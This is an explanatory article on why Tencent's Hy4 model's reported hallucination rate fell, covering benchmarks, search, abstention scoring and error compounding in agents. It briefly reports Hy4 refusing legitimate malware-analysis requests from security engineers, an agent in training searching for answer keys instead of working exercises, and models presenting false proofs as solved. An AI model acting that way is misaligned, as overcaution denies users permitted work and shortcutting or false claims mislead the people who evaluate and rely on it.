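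Other strong models also guess as freely as Hy4. *Bigger models are not the way*, a developer's June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists hallucination rates from the older version of AA-Omniscience. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 94% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 86%, but Claude Fable 5 had 48% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had 28%. GLM-5.2 is also an open model and almost the same size as Hy4, with 753 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active, so a model of Hy4's size can evidently abstain far more often than Hy4 does.

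The comparison is only rough, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, before Hy4 came out. It removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, which lowered most net scores. The hallucination rates probably changed less, because each model's rate is calculated only from the questions it didn't answer correctly. Removing a question that a model had answered correctly therefore doesn't change its rate.

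According to Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. If Hy4 cut its hallucination rate from 89% to 4% and changed in no other way, its index score would rise by only about four points, from 35 to 39, so the score is a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

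The 89% also can't show whether Hy4 improved between August and November, since 数智奔流 gives no rate for the preview. Vals AI, another company that tests models, did compare the two versions, but on how well they complete practical tasks. Radar Digital's news report *Tencent Hy4* (2026) gives a rise in accuracy on the Vals Index from 53.21% to 59.35%, and a rise in the score on tasks in a computer terminal from 8.08% to 39.39%. These results are good outside evidence that the final version is more capable, especially with tools. They are weak evidence about hallucination, because inventing a result lowers a model's score as much as reporting honestly that it got stuck.

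Outsiders could measure the change in closed-book hallucination fairly cheaply by running both versions on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, which made up 10% of the original test. Scores on these questions are a good guide to scores on the rest. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

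### How 89% and about 5% can both be true

The two rates have different bases. The 89% is a share of the questions Hy4 failed to answer correctly from memory, while Tencent's rate comes from a test in which the model could look things up. Good search can make failures rare without changing what the model does when it fails.

Suppose Hy4 gets 1,000 questions, finds the answers to 950 of them by searching, and gets all of those right. It can't answer the other 50 from search or memory, and it guesses wrongly on 89% of them. It would then hallucinate on about 45 questions, or roughly 4.5% of the total, which is slightly less than the lower of Tencent's two figures.

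The next table varies the number of answers that search finds. The last column shows the result for a model that guesses wrongly on only 4% of the questions it can't answer, like the most cautious models on AA-Omniscience.

| Answers found, out of 1,000 | Wrong answers at an 89% rate | Wrong answers at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 44.5 | 2 |
| 900 | 89 | 4 |
| 800 | 178 | 8 |
| 500 | 445 | 20 |

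Both models look reliable when search works well. When it finds only half of the answers, the cautious model is still wrong just 2% of the time, while the other is wrong almost half the time. An error rate measured with good search therefore doesn't predict how a model will behave with poor search.

On these assumptions, even the fall Tencent reported could have happened without any change in guessing. A model that guesses wrongly on 89% of the questions it can't answer would have a hallucination rate of 15.76% if search missed about 18% of the answers, and 5.45% if search missed about 6%.

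The assumption that Hy4 never misreads a page is too generous. If Tencent's test had 330 questions, as its percentages suggest, guessing caused only one of final Hy4's 18 hallucinations. At an 89% rate, one wrong guess would mean that search had left only about one question unanswered, which is hard to believe for a test designed to find hallucinations. Hy4 probably abstains more often after a failed search than in a closed-book test, because an empty results page clearly shows that information is missing, and the model gets no such sign when it answers from memory.

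The risk of wrong answers is greatest when Hy4 doesn't search. Suppose it gets the same 1,000 questions with search switched off and answers 400 correctly from memory. If it gives wrong answers to 89% of the other 600, that makes 534 wrong answers, 12 times as many as with good search. The weights don't include a search engine, so people who download them have to add one or supply the documents themselves. Developers who use Hy4 through an API (a connection between their own software and the model) also have to make sure it can search or supply the documents.

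Even when search is on, it doesn't help if the answer is in a company's private files, behind a paywall or on a site that blocks the request, or if it was never online, like the missing annual report of Harrow & Pell. A user who has seen Hy4 answer 20 ordinary questions correctly could easily trust it on such a question too, although the average of 4.5% doesn't apply there. If the model has found no source, its answer deserves about as much trust as one from the closed-book test. Users can protect themselves by asking Hy4 for a source for every important figure, opening the link, and treating any figure without a source as a guess.

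### Open problems in mathematics

Hy4's answers acknowledged failure much more often in Tencent's test on 140 unsolved mathematics problems, published on 4 December. Hy4 solved 52 of the problems in at least one attempt. 凤凰网 reported three percentages for Hy4, each with a different base.

| Result | Hy4 | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 26.4% | All attempts |
| Claimed solution wrong | 9.5% | Attempts in which Hy4 claimed a solution |
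| Failure admitted | 95.7% | Attempts that didn't solve the problem |

The three figures are nearly consistent. In 1,000 attempts, Hy4 would solve the problem 264 times and fail 736 times. It would report about 704 of those failures, leaving about 32 unreported. If all 32 were false claims of success, about 10.7% of Hy4's 296 claimed solutions would be wrong. The reported 9.5% would require about 28 false claims.

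Rounding can't explain a difference of roughly four attempts in 1,000. Perhaps a few attempts ended without a claim or an admission, for instance because the model ran out of space partway through a proof. Tencent may also have averaged the percentages over problems instead of pooling all the attempts. Either way, the difference is too small to affect the main result.

Under AA-Omniscience's formula, Hy4's hallucination rate in mathematics would be the share of unsolved attempts that it presented as solved, which is about 4%. That equals the lowest rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, where Hy4 scores 89%. Hy4 can therefore abstain, and it does so when it fails to finish a proof, but it rarely does when it fails to remember a fact.

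A likely reason is that a gap in a proof is easier to detect than a wrong date or name. The model writes out each step and can check whether it follows from the one before. When Hy4 gives the year a company went public, it has no steps to check, and 2011 looks as plausible as 2014. The mathematics result is therefore no reason to trust Hy4's dates and names.

The clearest example of this honesty comes from Hammer's problem, a 65-year-old question in geometric tomography, the study of how to work out a shape from X-ray pictures or slices of it. According to 凤凰网, Hy4 made eight attempts, solved the problem in one and reported failure in the other seven. It showed that X-rays from two points don't always determine a convex body (a solid shape without dents) by constructing two different convex bodies whose directed X-ray data from those points are identical. HyProver, a system of several cooperating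 agents that Tencent released at the same time, then extended the result to higher dimensions.

About one in ten of Hy4's claimed solutions was wrong, compared with one in seven for Kimi K3.1 Pro and nearly one in five for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that fails often can still be very useful to a mathematician if it reports its failures. Reported failures use some computing time but don't need close reading, whereas checking seven false proofs could take weeks.

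OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol did better than these rivals in the test. It solved 59.3% of the problems in a single attempt, more than twice Hy4's share, at an average cost of $1.55 per problem, compared with $4.81 for Hy4. The report in 凤凰网 shows that Hy4 makes false claims less often than Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't compare Hy4's rate with GPT-6.1 Sol's, so Hy4 may not be the most reliable choice for this work.

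Tencent also published Hy4's complete reasoning on the 52 problems it solved. Mathematicians can use it to study how the model found its proofs and what it wrote when an attempt failed. But they can't recalculate the 9.5% from it, because it leaves out any false claims the model made on the other 88 problems.

### What journalists found

Chinese journalists have given Hy4 longer tasks that look more like ordinary work. In *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 compared Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in WorkBuddy by asking each to build an interactive 3D website that teaches how a four-cylinder engine works, then open it in a browser and test it. Both produced a working site. Hy4 took 44 minutes and Kimi took 73, although Hy4 wrote nearly three times as many tokens.

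Hy4 found and fixed a legend that covered the crankshaft and a hint that hid the cylinder numbers. It also wrote 55 automatic checks, and the site passed all of them. That is weak evidence that the site is correct, because a model that gets the engine wrong will probably repeat the error in its checks. In this case Hy4 got the engine right. With the crankshaft at 0°, its site showed the first cylinder in the power stroke, the second in exhaust, the third in compression and the fourth in intake, which matches the usual firing order of 1-3-4-2. But many textbooks give that order, so Hy4 had little reason to invent anything.

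The inn trial by 数智奔流 was a better test of hallucination, because Hy4 had to mark anything it couldn't see clearly as uncertain. Besides the mix-up between the bell and the vine, the reviewers found a problem with the total. Hy4's work was fairly careful, but a stock list that recorded its 67 numbered boxes as 67 objects would be wrong, because some boxes surrounded a whole group of items and the same object could appear under two headings.

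In another of the column's trials, Hy4 had to rebuild the inn in Blender from a photograph. The computer didn't have the program, so Hy4 downloaded a portable copy and finished the model in half an hour. It turned a staircase with a bend into a straight one and gave all the lattice windows the same pattern. These simplifications are harmless for a film set but would be false data in a survey of a real building. Some mistakes in the trials may not be Hy4's. An animated film of the inn had the wrong street layout, but the billing records suggest that a separate video model generated the pictures.

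Research reports are closer to the work for which Tencent promoted its hallucination figures. The financial newspaper's comparison of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu must have involved more than 70 documents, but 数智奔流 does not say how many figures in the result were wrong. If Hy4 took ten figures from each of 70 documents and got 1% of them wrong, the comparison would contain seven wrong figures and could still read well.

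A single trial would prove little even if someone checked every figure. If the preview hallucinated in 15.76% of its answers, it would still answer a single question without a hallucination 84% of the time. Final Hy4, at 5.45%, would do so 95% of the time, so one clean answer hardly distinguishes between them. A tester would need 18 clean answers in a row to make a rate as high as the preview's implausible, meaning that a model with that rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 5.45% by the same standard would take 54 clean answers in a row.

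Repeating a task matters as much as adding new ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated attempts and all the prompts in a group. A journalist who tries one prompt once will usually miss the failures that a daily user will run into.

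A single trial can also make a model look worse than it is. Hy4 solved Hammer's problem in one of eight attempts, so a reporter who looked at one attempt at random would probably have concluded that Hy4 couldn't solve it.

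## What could have lowered the rate

More than one of the changes Tencent made between Hy4 preview and final Hy4 could have reduced hallucinations. Tencent increased both the data and the amount of training in pre-training and post-training, according to 每日经济新闻's *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (2026), a notice in a Chinese financial newspaper. Tencent's press release says it also worked on search, with the aims of retrieving current information, combining several sources and checking that the facts are consistent.

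Neither the press release nor the launch reports include a test that isolates the effect of any one change. Such a test would compare two versions of the model that differ in a single respect, for instance one with the search training and one without it. Training each extra version of a model with 770 billion parameters is expensive.

Even Tencent may not know which change mattered most. On 21 November the Hunyuan team, which develops the Hy models, answered questions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology column 字母榜, reports that one researcher said the team had done fewer controlled experiments on training data before training began than they would have liked. The researcher had wanted to separate the factors and see which one worked. The remark was about training data in general,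 not hallucination, but it makes a precise breakdown of the fall unlikely.

The final version also scored 12.03 percentage points higher than the preview on an investment research benchmark run by Rabyte, a financial AI company. This suggests that Hy4 got better at research, but it doesn't show why, because the score reflects all the changes together.

### Finding the right page

Search can fail at several points. The model has to recognise that it needs to look something up, write a query, pick a promising result, open the page and find the relevant passage. If any step fails, the model lacks the evidence and either abstains or guesses.

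In the earlier example, the model found no operating margin for Harrow & Pell and guessed 6.8%, when the real figure was 5.9%. A model that searches better would search again when it didn't find the margin. Suppose its second query finds a filing with an operating profit of £12.5 million. The model checks that the filing covers the same year as the annual report, then divides the profit by the revenue of £212 million and gets 5.9% without having to guess.

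A modest improvement in search could produce the whole fall, even in a model that guesses from memory as freely as Hy4 does. One extra query per question would cut the share of missed answers from 18% to 6% if it found two-thirds of the answers the first query missed.

Zhidongxi's SpaceX trial, described in *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), is an example of this persistence. When the PDF of the quarterly earnings update it needed was downloading very slowly, Hy4 took the same text from the US securities regulator's website and kept the PDF only for checking. A less persistent model might have filled the slides from memory. Zhidongxi doesn't report giving the preview the same task, so the trial is no evidence that this behaviour was new.

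### Staying close to the page

A model can answer wrongly even when the question contains all the evidence it needs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it replied "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably finds the single D. A model receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters, and spelling it out solves that problem.

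Hy4 preview may also make mistakes with long reports because its attention mechanism relates each new token to only some of the earlier ones. According to Tencent's model card, an indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens, about 0.2% of a full context window. If the selection leaves out the line with the profit figure, the model may take a number from a similar line or produce one from memory. The indexer selects again for each new token, so it may still pick up the missed line later, but a long report contains many similar lines that it could select instead.

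Post-training can reward a model for making claims that its sources support. The model answers a question using a set of pages, and a grader checks every claim against those pages and lowers the reward for each one they don't support. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to copy the right number with the right label. Tencent has not said that it trained Hy4 this way, although 凤凰网 lists better understanding of long texts and closer adherence to instructions among the improvements.

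This training has side effects. If the model learns to accept whatever it retrieves, it will repeat a page's mistakes, so it needs to compare sources. A grader that is too literal will penalise calculated figures such as the 5.9% margin because they appear on no page, and the model may stop making useful calculations.

If Tencent's test had 330 questions, guessing caused only about a third of the hallucinations that disappeared, so better searching and reading probably explain more of the fall than greater caution does.

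### Rewarding "I don't know"

Language models guess partly because of how they learn. In pre-training, a model can learn spelling well because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Their reasoning draws on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the number of facts that appear only once to estimate how many others never appeared. The model can only guess at those missing facts. The year a small freight company went public is likely to be one of these rare facts.

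The result applies to base models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer only the questions it can get right and abstain on the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rarely happens because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

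The paper proposes a penalty for wrong answers and a stated confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of 67%.)

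| Confidence | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a three-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

The proposal is for tests, but the same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and a program scores the results. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and is right twice. It gains 2 points for the right answers and loses 18 for the six mistakes, so its average score is −2, and training makes it more likely to abstain on such questions. If it is right seven times out of eight, the average is 0.5, and it keeps answering.

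By guessing less, the model also gives up some correct answers. Suppose a model is 93% confident on 800 questions, 70% confident on 100 and 30% confident on another 100, and that these confidence levels are accurate.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 844 | 156 | 0 |
| Answers only above 75% confidence | 744 | 56 | 200 |

The hallucination rate falls from 15.6% to 5.6% of all questions, close to the Chinese figures for Hy4, although the model has learned no new facts. It also gives 100 fewer correct answers. An analyst would probably accept that loss, because a gap in a table is easier to deal with than a false number, but someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz might not.

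The method works only if the model's confidence is higher for good guesses than for bad ones, and post-training can damage that link. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well (when it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time), but afterwards the match was worse. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. The larger scale of Tencent's post-training is therefore not enough to show that it made Hy4 hallucinate less.

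Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and don't train a model with the penalty. Tencent hasn't said whether it rewarded abstention when training Hy4. If it did, the effect didn't extend to every kind of question, since Hy4's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 89%.

### The cost of checking

A model can also reduce hallucinations by checking its answers before it sends them. It reopens the pages, compares each claim with them and corrects what doesn't match. This uses more tokens and makes the user wait longer. If 158 out of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and one round of checking repairs 60% of them, about 63 remain. A second round would leave about 25 if it worked equally well, but it probably wouldn't, because the model is likely to miss the same mistakes again. Too much checking can also add errors, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

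Hy4 preview checked its work too much, and Tencent meant its 7 September update to correct this. IT Home claimed markedly fewer turns per task and fewer tokens in its headline but gave no figures in the article. If final Hy4 kept this change, it reached its lower hallucination rate with less checking than the August preview, or at least with better-targeted checks. Comparing each number with its source once takes less compute than rereading a whole answer three times, and it may catch more errors.

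When Hy3's hallucination rate fell in July, the average time for tasks in WorkBuddy and other products also fell, by 34%, according to 凤凰网. The two results may come from different tasks, but they are evidence that a lower rate doesn't have to mean slower work.

The evidence for Hy4 is mixed. Zhidongxi's tester found that small changes to a website took only a minute or two, and that the model's reasoning looked more concise than the preview's. But final Hy4 was slow on a larger job. DoNews's *Hy4发布，我们让它写了份腾讯研报* (2026) reports that the model took nearly two hours on an investment report about Tencent, produced several error messages and used up the news site's free allowance. Some of that time may have gone into useful checking, but the account doesn't show how much.

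Asked on Reddit which behaviour was hardest to improve in post-training, the Hunyuan team named "overthinking". Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team said Hy4 is meant to be as intelligent as possible and that its overly long reasoning is a known issue. So final Hy4 still reasons at length two months after the September update, and the extra reasoning could account for part of the lower rate.

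Tencent shortened reasoning further in Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model. It first trained flash to imitate the larger model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning to limit the length of its reasoning. 字母榜 reports that this halved the number of tokens flash wrote per task. On WorkIndex, Tencent's internal test of office tasks, flash scores 42.1 and Hy4 51.4, but flash costs about a twentieth as much per task. The gap in scores doesn't measure how shorter reasoning affects quality, because the models also differ in size. A comparison of flash before and after the limit would measure that effect, and it would be more useful here if it included a hallucination rate.

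More frequent abstention could also have lowered the rate, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The final version completes more tasks than the preview in both Vals AI's tests and Rabyte's benchmark, and a model that had only learned to give up more often would probably do worse in both. The final version could still abstain more often on the questions in Tencent's search test, but the press release doesn't include the number of abstentions in that test or the number of steps or searches per question.

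Hy4 also refuses some requests for safety reasons. For example, a security engineer who asks for help analysing malicious software might get a refusal meant for attackers. The Hunyuan team said it still needed to reduce such mistakes. These refusals matter little for the hallucination rate unless Tencent's test contains questions of this kind, in which case each refusal would count as an answer without a hallucination.

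### A lower rate without a better model

Tencent could have lowered the rate without making Hy4 more reliable in everyday use, for example by tuning the model to the test. To do this, a team runs the test, studies the failures, trains the model on similar questions and runs the test again. The model's real skills can improve too, but its score usually improves more because the training concentrates on what the test contains.

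The Hunyuan team relies heavily on its own tests. On the Sinica Podcast, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, called choosing the right evaluation the most critical part of post-training. On Reddit, the team said it fixes problems with better training data and various internal tests, and doesn't deliberately chase public rankings, according to Yicai Global. This is a sensible way to build a product, but an internal test used to guide training is no longer an independent measure of the result.

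According to its announcement of the preview, Tencent also used the preview in this work, and the results of each experiment fed into the next round. If Tencent revised its search test in the same period, the comparison is fair only if it ran the preview and the final release on the same edition of the test.

Picking the best of several versions can lower the measured rate through luck. If ten candidate versions of Hy4 all had a true hallucination rate of 7.2%, the lowest measured rate would be about 5% on a test of 330 questions, assuming their results were independent. The effect would be smaller in practice because results on the same questions wouldn't be fully independent.

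Tuning could even explain why Tencent's two sets of figures differ. Suppose Tencent built one test partly from questions that the preview got wrong, then trained the final version on similar ones. The preview would have a higher hallucination rate on that test than on new questions, and the final version would have a lower one. The figures fit this pattern if the Chinese test was the one built this way, since the preview's rate is higher in Chinese than in English and the final version's is lower. Chance could produce the same pattern, and there is no direct evidence that Tencent built its test like this. If it did, the English figures would be the better guide to what users can expect.

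A model with web access can also find a shortcut. The Hunyuan team told Reddit users that an agent in training may search for the answer to an exercise instead of working it out. The researchers have to block that route before they can tell whether the training taught the model anything. The problem is subtler in a search test, where the model is supposed to look for the answer. If the questions come from a public collection, it may find the answer key instead. It would then have a low hallucination rate on those questions without being any better at finding Harrow & Pell's operating margin.

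The search tool may also have changed. Tencent's phrase "targeted search optimisation" could mean that it trained the model to search better, improved the search engine the model uses, or both. The difference hardly matters to people who use Hy4 in WorkBuddy, as long as the answers are right, but it matters a great deal to people who download the weights, because they wouldn't benefit from a better search engine at Tencent. If the engine did improve, the preview might have shown much of the same improvement when connected to it.

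A tester could also lower the rate by allowing more searches per question, turning on longer reasoning or adding an instruction to abstain when unsure. The instruction alone may have little effect. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

Outsiders could separate some of these explanations by testing both versions with the same saved pages, settings and number format. The format needs to be specified because Tencent also publishes compressed copies of the weights. The pages would contain the answers to only half of the questions. Wrong answers to those questions would mostly measure how well each version reads, and wrong answers to the rest would mostly measure how readily it guesses. If the two versions matched each other on both sets, the fall Tencent reported would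 probably have come from the search tool, the settings or the choice of questions.

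## Whether errors compound when an agent works in many steps

Some commentators on Hy4 argue that a lower hallucination rate matters most for agents, because an invented number carries over into later steps and an agent has more chances to invent one in a longer task. If they are right, the fall Tencent reported would make a much bigger difference to a 20-step task in WorkBuddy than to a single question.

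Errors compound when each additional step that could go wrong makes a task more likely to fail. This does happen, but how much errors compound for Hy4 depends on how many of the model's false statements spoil a result, and Tencent's hallucination rate doesn't measure that.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has *n* steps and each step fails with probability *p*. If the failures are independent and a single one ruins the task, then

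chance of success = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses Tencent's two sets of hallucination rates as *p*.

| Steps | Preview, Chinese figures | Final Hy4, Chinese figures | Preview, English figures | Final Hy4, English figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 95% | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 42% | 76% | 50% | 69% |
| 10 | 18% | 57% | 25% | 47% |
| 20 | 3% | 33% | 6% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 6% | 0.1% | 2% |

By the Chinese figures, final Hy4 is only slightly more likely than the preview to get a single step right, but three times as likely to finish ten steps and ten times as likely to finish 20. These ratios can mislead, because at 50 steps final Hy4 succeeds about 300 times as often as the preview but still fails 94% of the time. The gain in percentage points is largest at about ten steps, so a ten-step example favors the final version more than a shorter or longer one would.

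The gap between Tencent's two sets of figures also grows with the length of the task. Final Hy4's two success rates differ by less than two percentage points on a single step but by almost ten points over ten steps.

The same formula also gives the length of task a model can handle. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level. For a level of 50%, the result is

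number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

Based on the Chinese figures, the longest manageable task is about four steps for the preview and 12 for final Hy4, so cutting the failure rate to a third makes the manageable task about three times as long. Based on the English figures, the lengths are five and nine steps.

Sinha and colleagues point out that this formula, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism about agents, also gives reason for optimism. An improvement too small to notice in a chatbot can double the length of task an agent can finish. Under the formula, a model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.5% right has about the same chance of completing 138.

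### What counts as a step

All these numbers are calculated as if Tencent's hallucination rate were a failure rate per step, which it probably isn't. The rate's denominator is unknown, and the result for the same ten-step task varies enormously depending on it.

Each answer in Tencent's search test took several steps. If Tencent counted answers, the 5.45% already includes any compounding among those steps, and at five steps per answer, a ten-step task amounts to only two answers. If Tencent counted claims, an agent that writes ten claims per step has 100 chances to make an error in the same task.

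| What the rate measures | Preview, ten steps | Final Hy4, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that take five steps each | 71% | 89% |
| Single steps | 18% | 57% |
| Claims, with ten in each step | Almost 0% | 0.4% |

In the Chinese figures, the final version succeeds a quarter more often than the preview on the first reading and three times as often on the second.

Many of an agent's steps also make no factual claims. Opening a file, renaming a column or running a formula can go wrong, but those errors aren't hallucinations. If only five steps of a 20-step task produce factual statements, the success rates are 42% and 76%, the same as for a five-step task, instead of 3% and 33%.

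Tencent's own test of WorkBuddy is evidence that the rate of fatal errors per step is much lower than 5.45%. Tencent reported that Hy4 passed 96.15% of the tasks. If those tasks had ten steps each, no more than about 0.4% of steps can have contained a fatal error. If the test had only 26 tasks, the real figure could be as high as 2%, still well below 5.45%. The weakness of this comparison is that Tencent may have passed a tidy spreadsheet without checking every number in it.

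### Harmless errors and repaired ones

The formula also assumes that any error ruins the task. Suppose an agent has to compare the operating margins of Harrow & Pell, the imaginary freight company, with those of two rivals. The comparison fails if the agent gets the margin wrong, but it is still right if the agent only misstates the number of electric lorries, even though the report then contains a false statement. If only one hallucination in four affects the result, the Chinese figures give a success rate over 20 steps of 45% for the preview and 76% for final Hy4.

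Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. The recovery rate, *c*, is the share of an agent's errors that it notices and repairs before they spoil the result. Only the remaining errors count, so the formula becomes

chance of success = (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The next table gives the success rates for 20 steps.

| Recovery rate | Preview, Chinese figures | Final Hy4, Chinese figures | Preview, English figures | Final Hy4, English figures |
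|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 33% | 6% | 22% |
| 50% | 19% | 58% | 26% | 48% |
| 80% | 53% | 80% | 59% | 75% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The share of its errors that an agent repairs can matter as much as its hallucination rate. If the preview repaired 80% of its errors and the final version repaired none, the preview would do much better. Raising the preview's share from 80% to 93% would help it as much as the whole reported fall in hallucination rate.

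The table assumes that both versions repair the same share of their errors, which could easily be wrong. Tencent worked to reduce the preview's excessive checking, and some of that checking may have caught real mistakes. The errors that disappeared may also have been the obvious ones, which the preview would have repaired anyway. If the preview repaired 80% of its errors and final Hy4 repairs only 50% of its smaller number of errors, success over 20 steps rises from 53% to just 58%. If Tencent's training in checking facts instead raised the share it repairs to 90%, success rises to 90%.

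No published test measures Hy4's recovery rate for hallucinations. In the journalists' trials, the model repaired errors that it could see, such as the misplaced legend on its website, but not the mix-up between the bell and the vine, where nothing looked broken. A programming error often makes the program crash or print a strange result, but a false profit margin in a spreadsheet looks the same as a true one. The recovery rate is therefore probably lower for hallucinations than for programming errors.

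### Easy and hard tasks

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over all tasks, whereas real errors cluster. The model may have no trouble with a question about a large listed company but struggle at almost every step of one about a private freight company.

Suppose three-quarters of tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and the rest are hard, with a 60% chance. The average failure rate per step is 15.75%, almost the same as the preview's rate in the Chinese figures. If every task had that average rate, 18% of ten-step tasks would succeed. With this mixture, 68% succeed, because the model completes 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

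Suppose a new version cuts the per-step failure rate on hard tasks from 60% to 19%. The average across all tasks falls to 5.5%, close to final Hy4's rate, but the share of tasks completed rises only from 68% to 71%, because a 19% chance of failure at each of ten steps still makes most hard tasks fail.

The new version could also reach the same average by making most of the hard tasks easy. If only 7.5% of tasks remain hard and still fail at the old rate of 60%, the model completes 84% of all tasks. So the same fall in the average rate can raise the completion rate by three percentage points or by 16. Tencent would have to publish its results by question type to show which figure is closer.

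### A long task made of very easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how task length alone affects models' performance. They gave each model a prompt containing a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter English words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task therefore required no outside knowledge or planning.

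Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step almost perfectly right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. It must therefore have made mistakes in at least 4.5% of turns on average, many more than its first step suggested. With a constant 99% accuracy, a model's chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

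The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. This could be because models get worse as their input gets longer, or because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

The researchers found both effects. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they added more errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

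Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Hy4's 770 billion parameters therefore do not protect it from this self-conditioning.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, making every earlier answer in the history wrong did not lower their accuracy at turn 100. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Hy4 is a reasoning model, so this kind of compounding probably affects it less, although nobody has published the same test for it.

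However, reasoning doesn't remove inherited errors. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model whose total is five too high at turn 3 and who adds correctly from then on will still be five too high at turn 100. Similarly, an invented margin in a spreadsheet can make every later result wrong even if every later formula is right.

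The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps, whereas a rate of 5.45% means about one in 18. But a step in an addition exercise is so different from an answer about a company's accounts that you can infer almost nothing about one failure rate from the other.

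The test is a limited model of office work. Its steps are all alike, only one plan is correct, and a model gets no credit for repairing an earlier mistake. According to the paper, good results on the test are necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. The paper also reports self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, which requires web research, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

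### How success falls with task length

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied longer and more varied work. They gave agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured how long people needed for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

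The best agent in that study, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, however much of it the agent has already done. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps.

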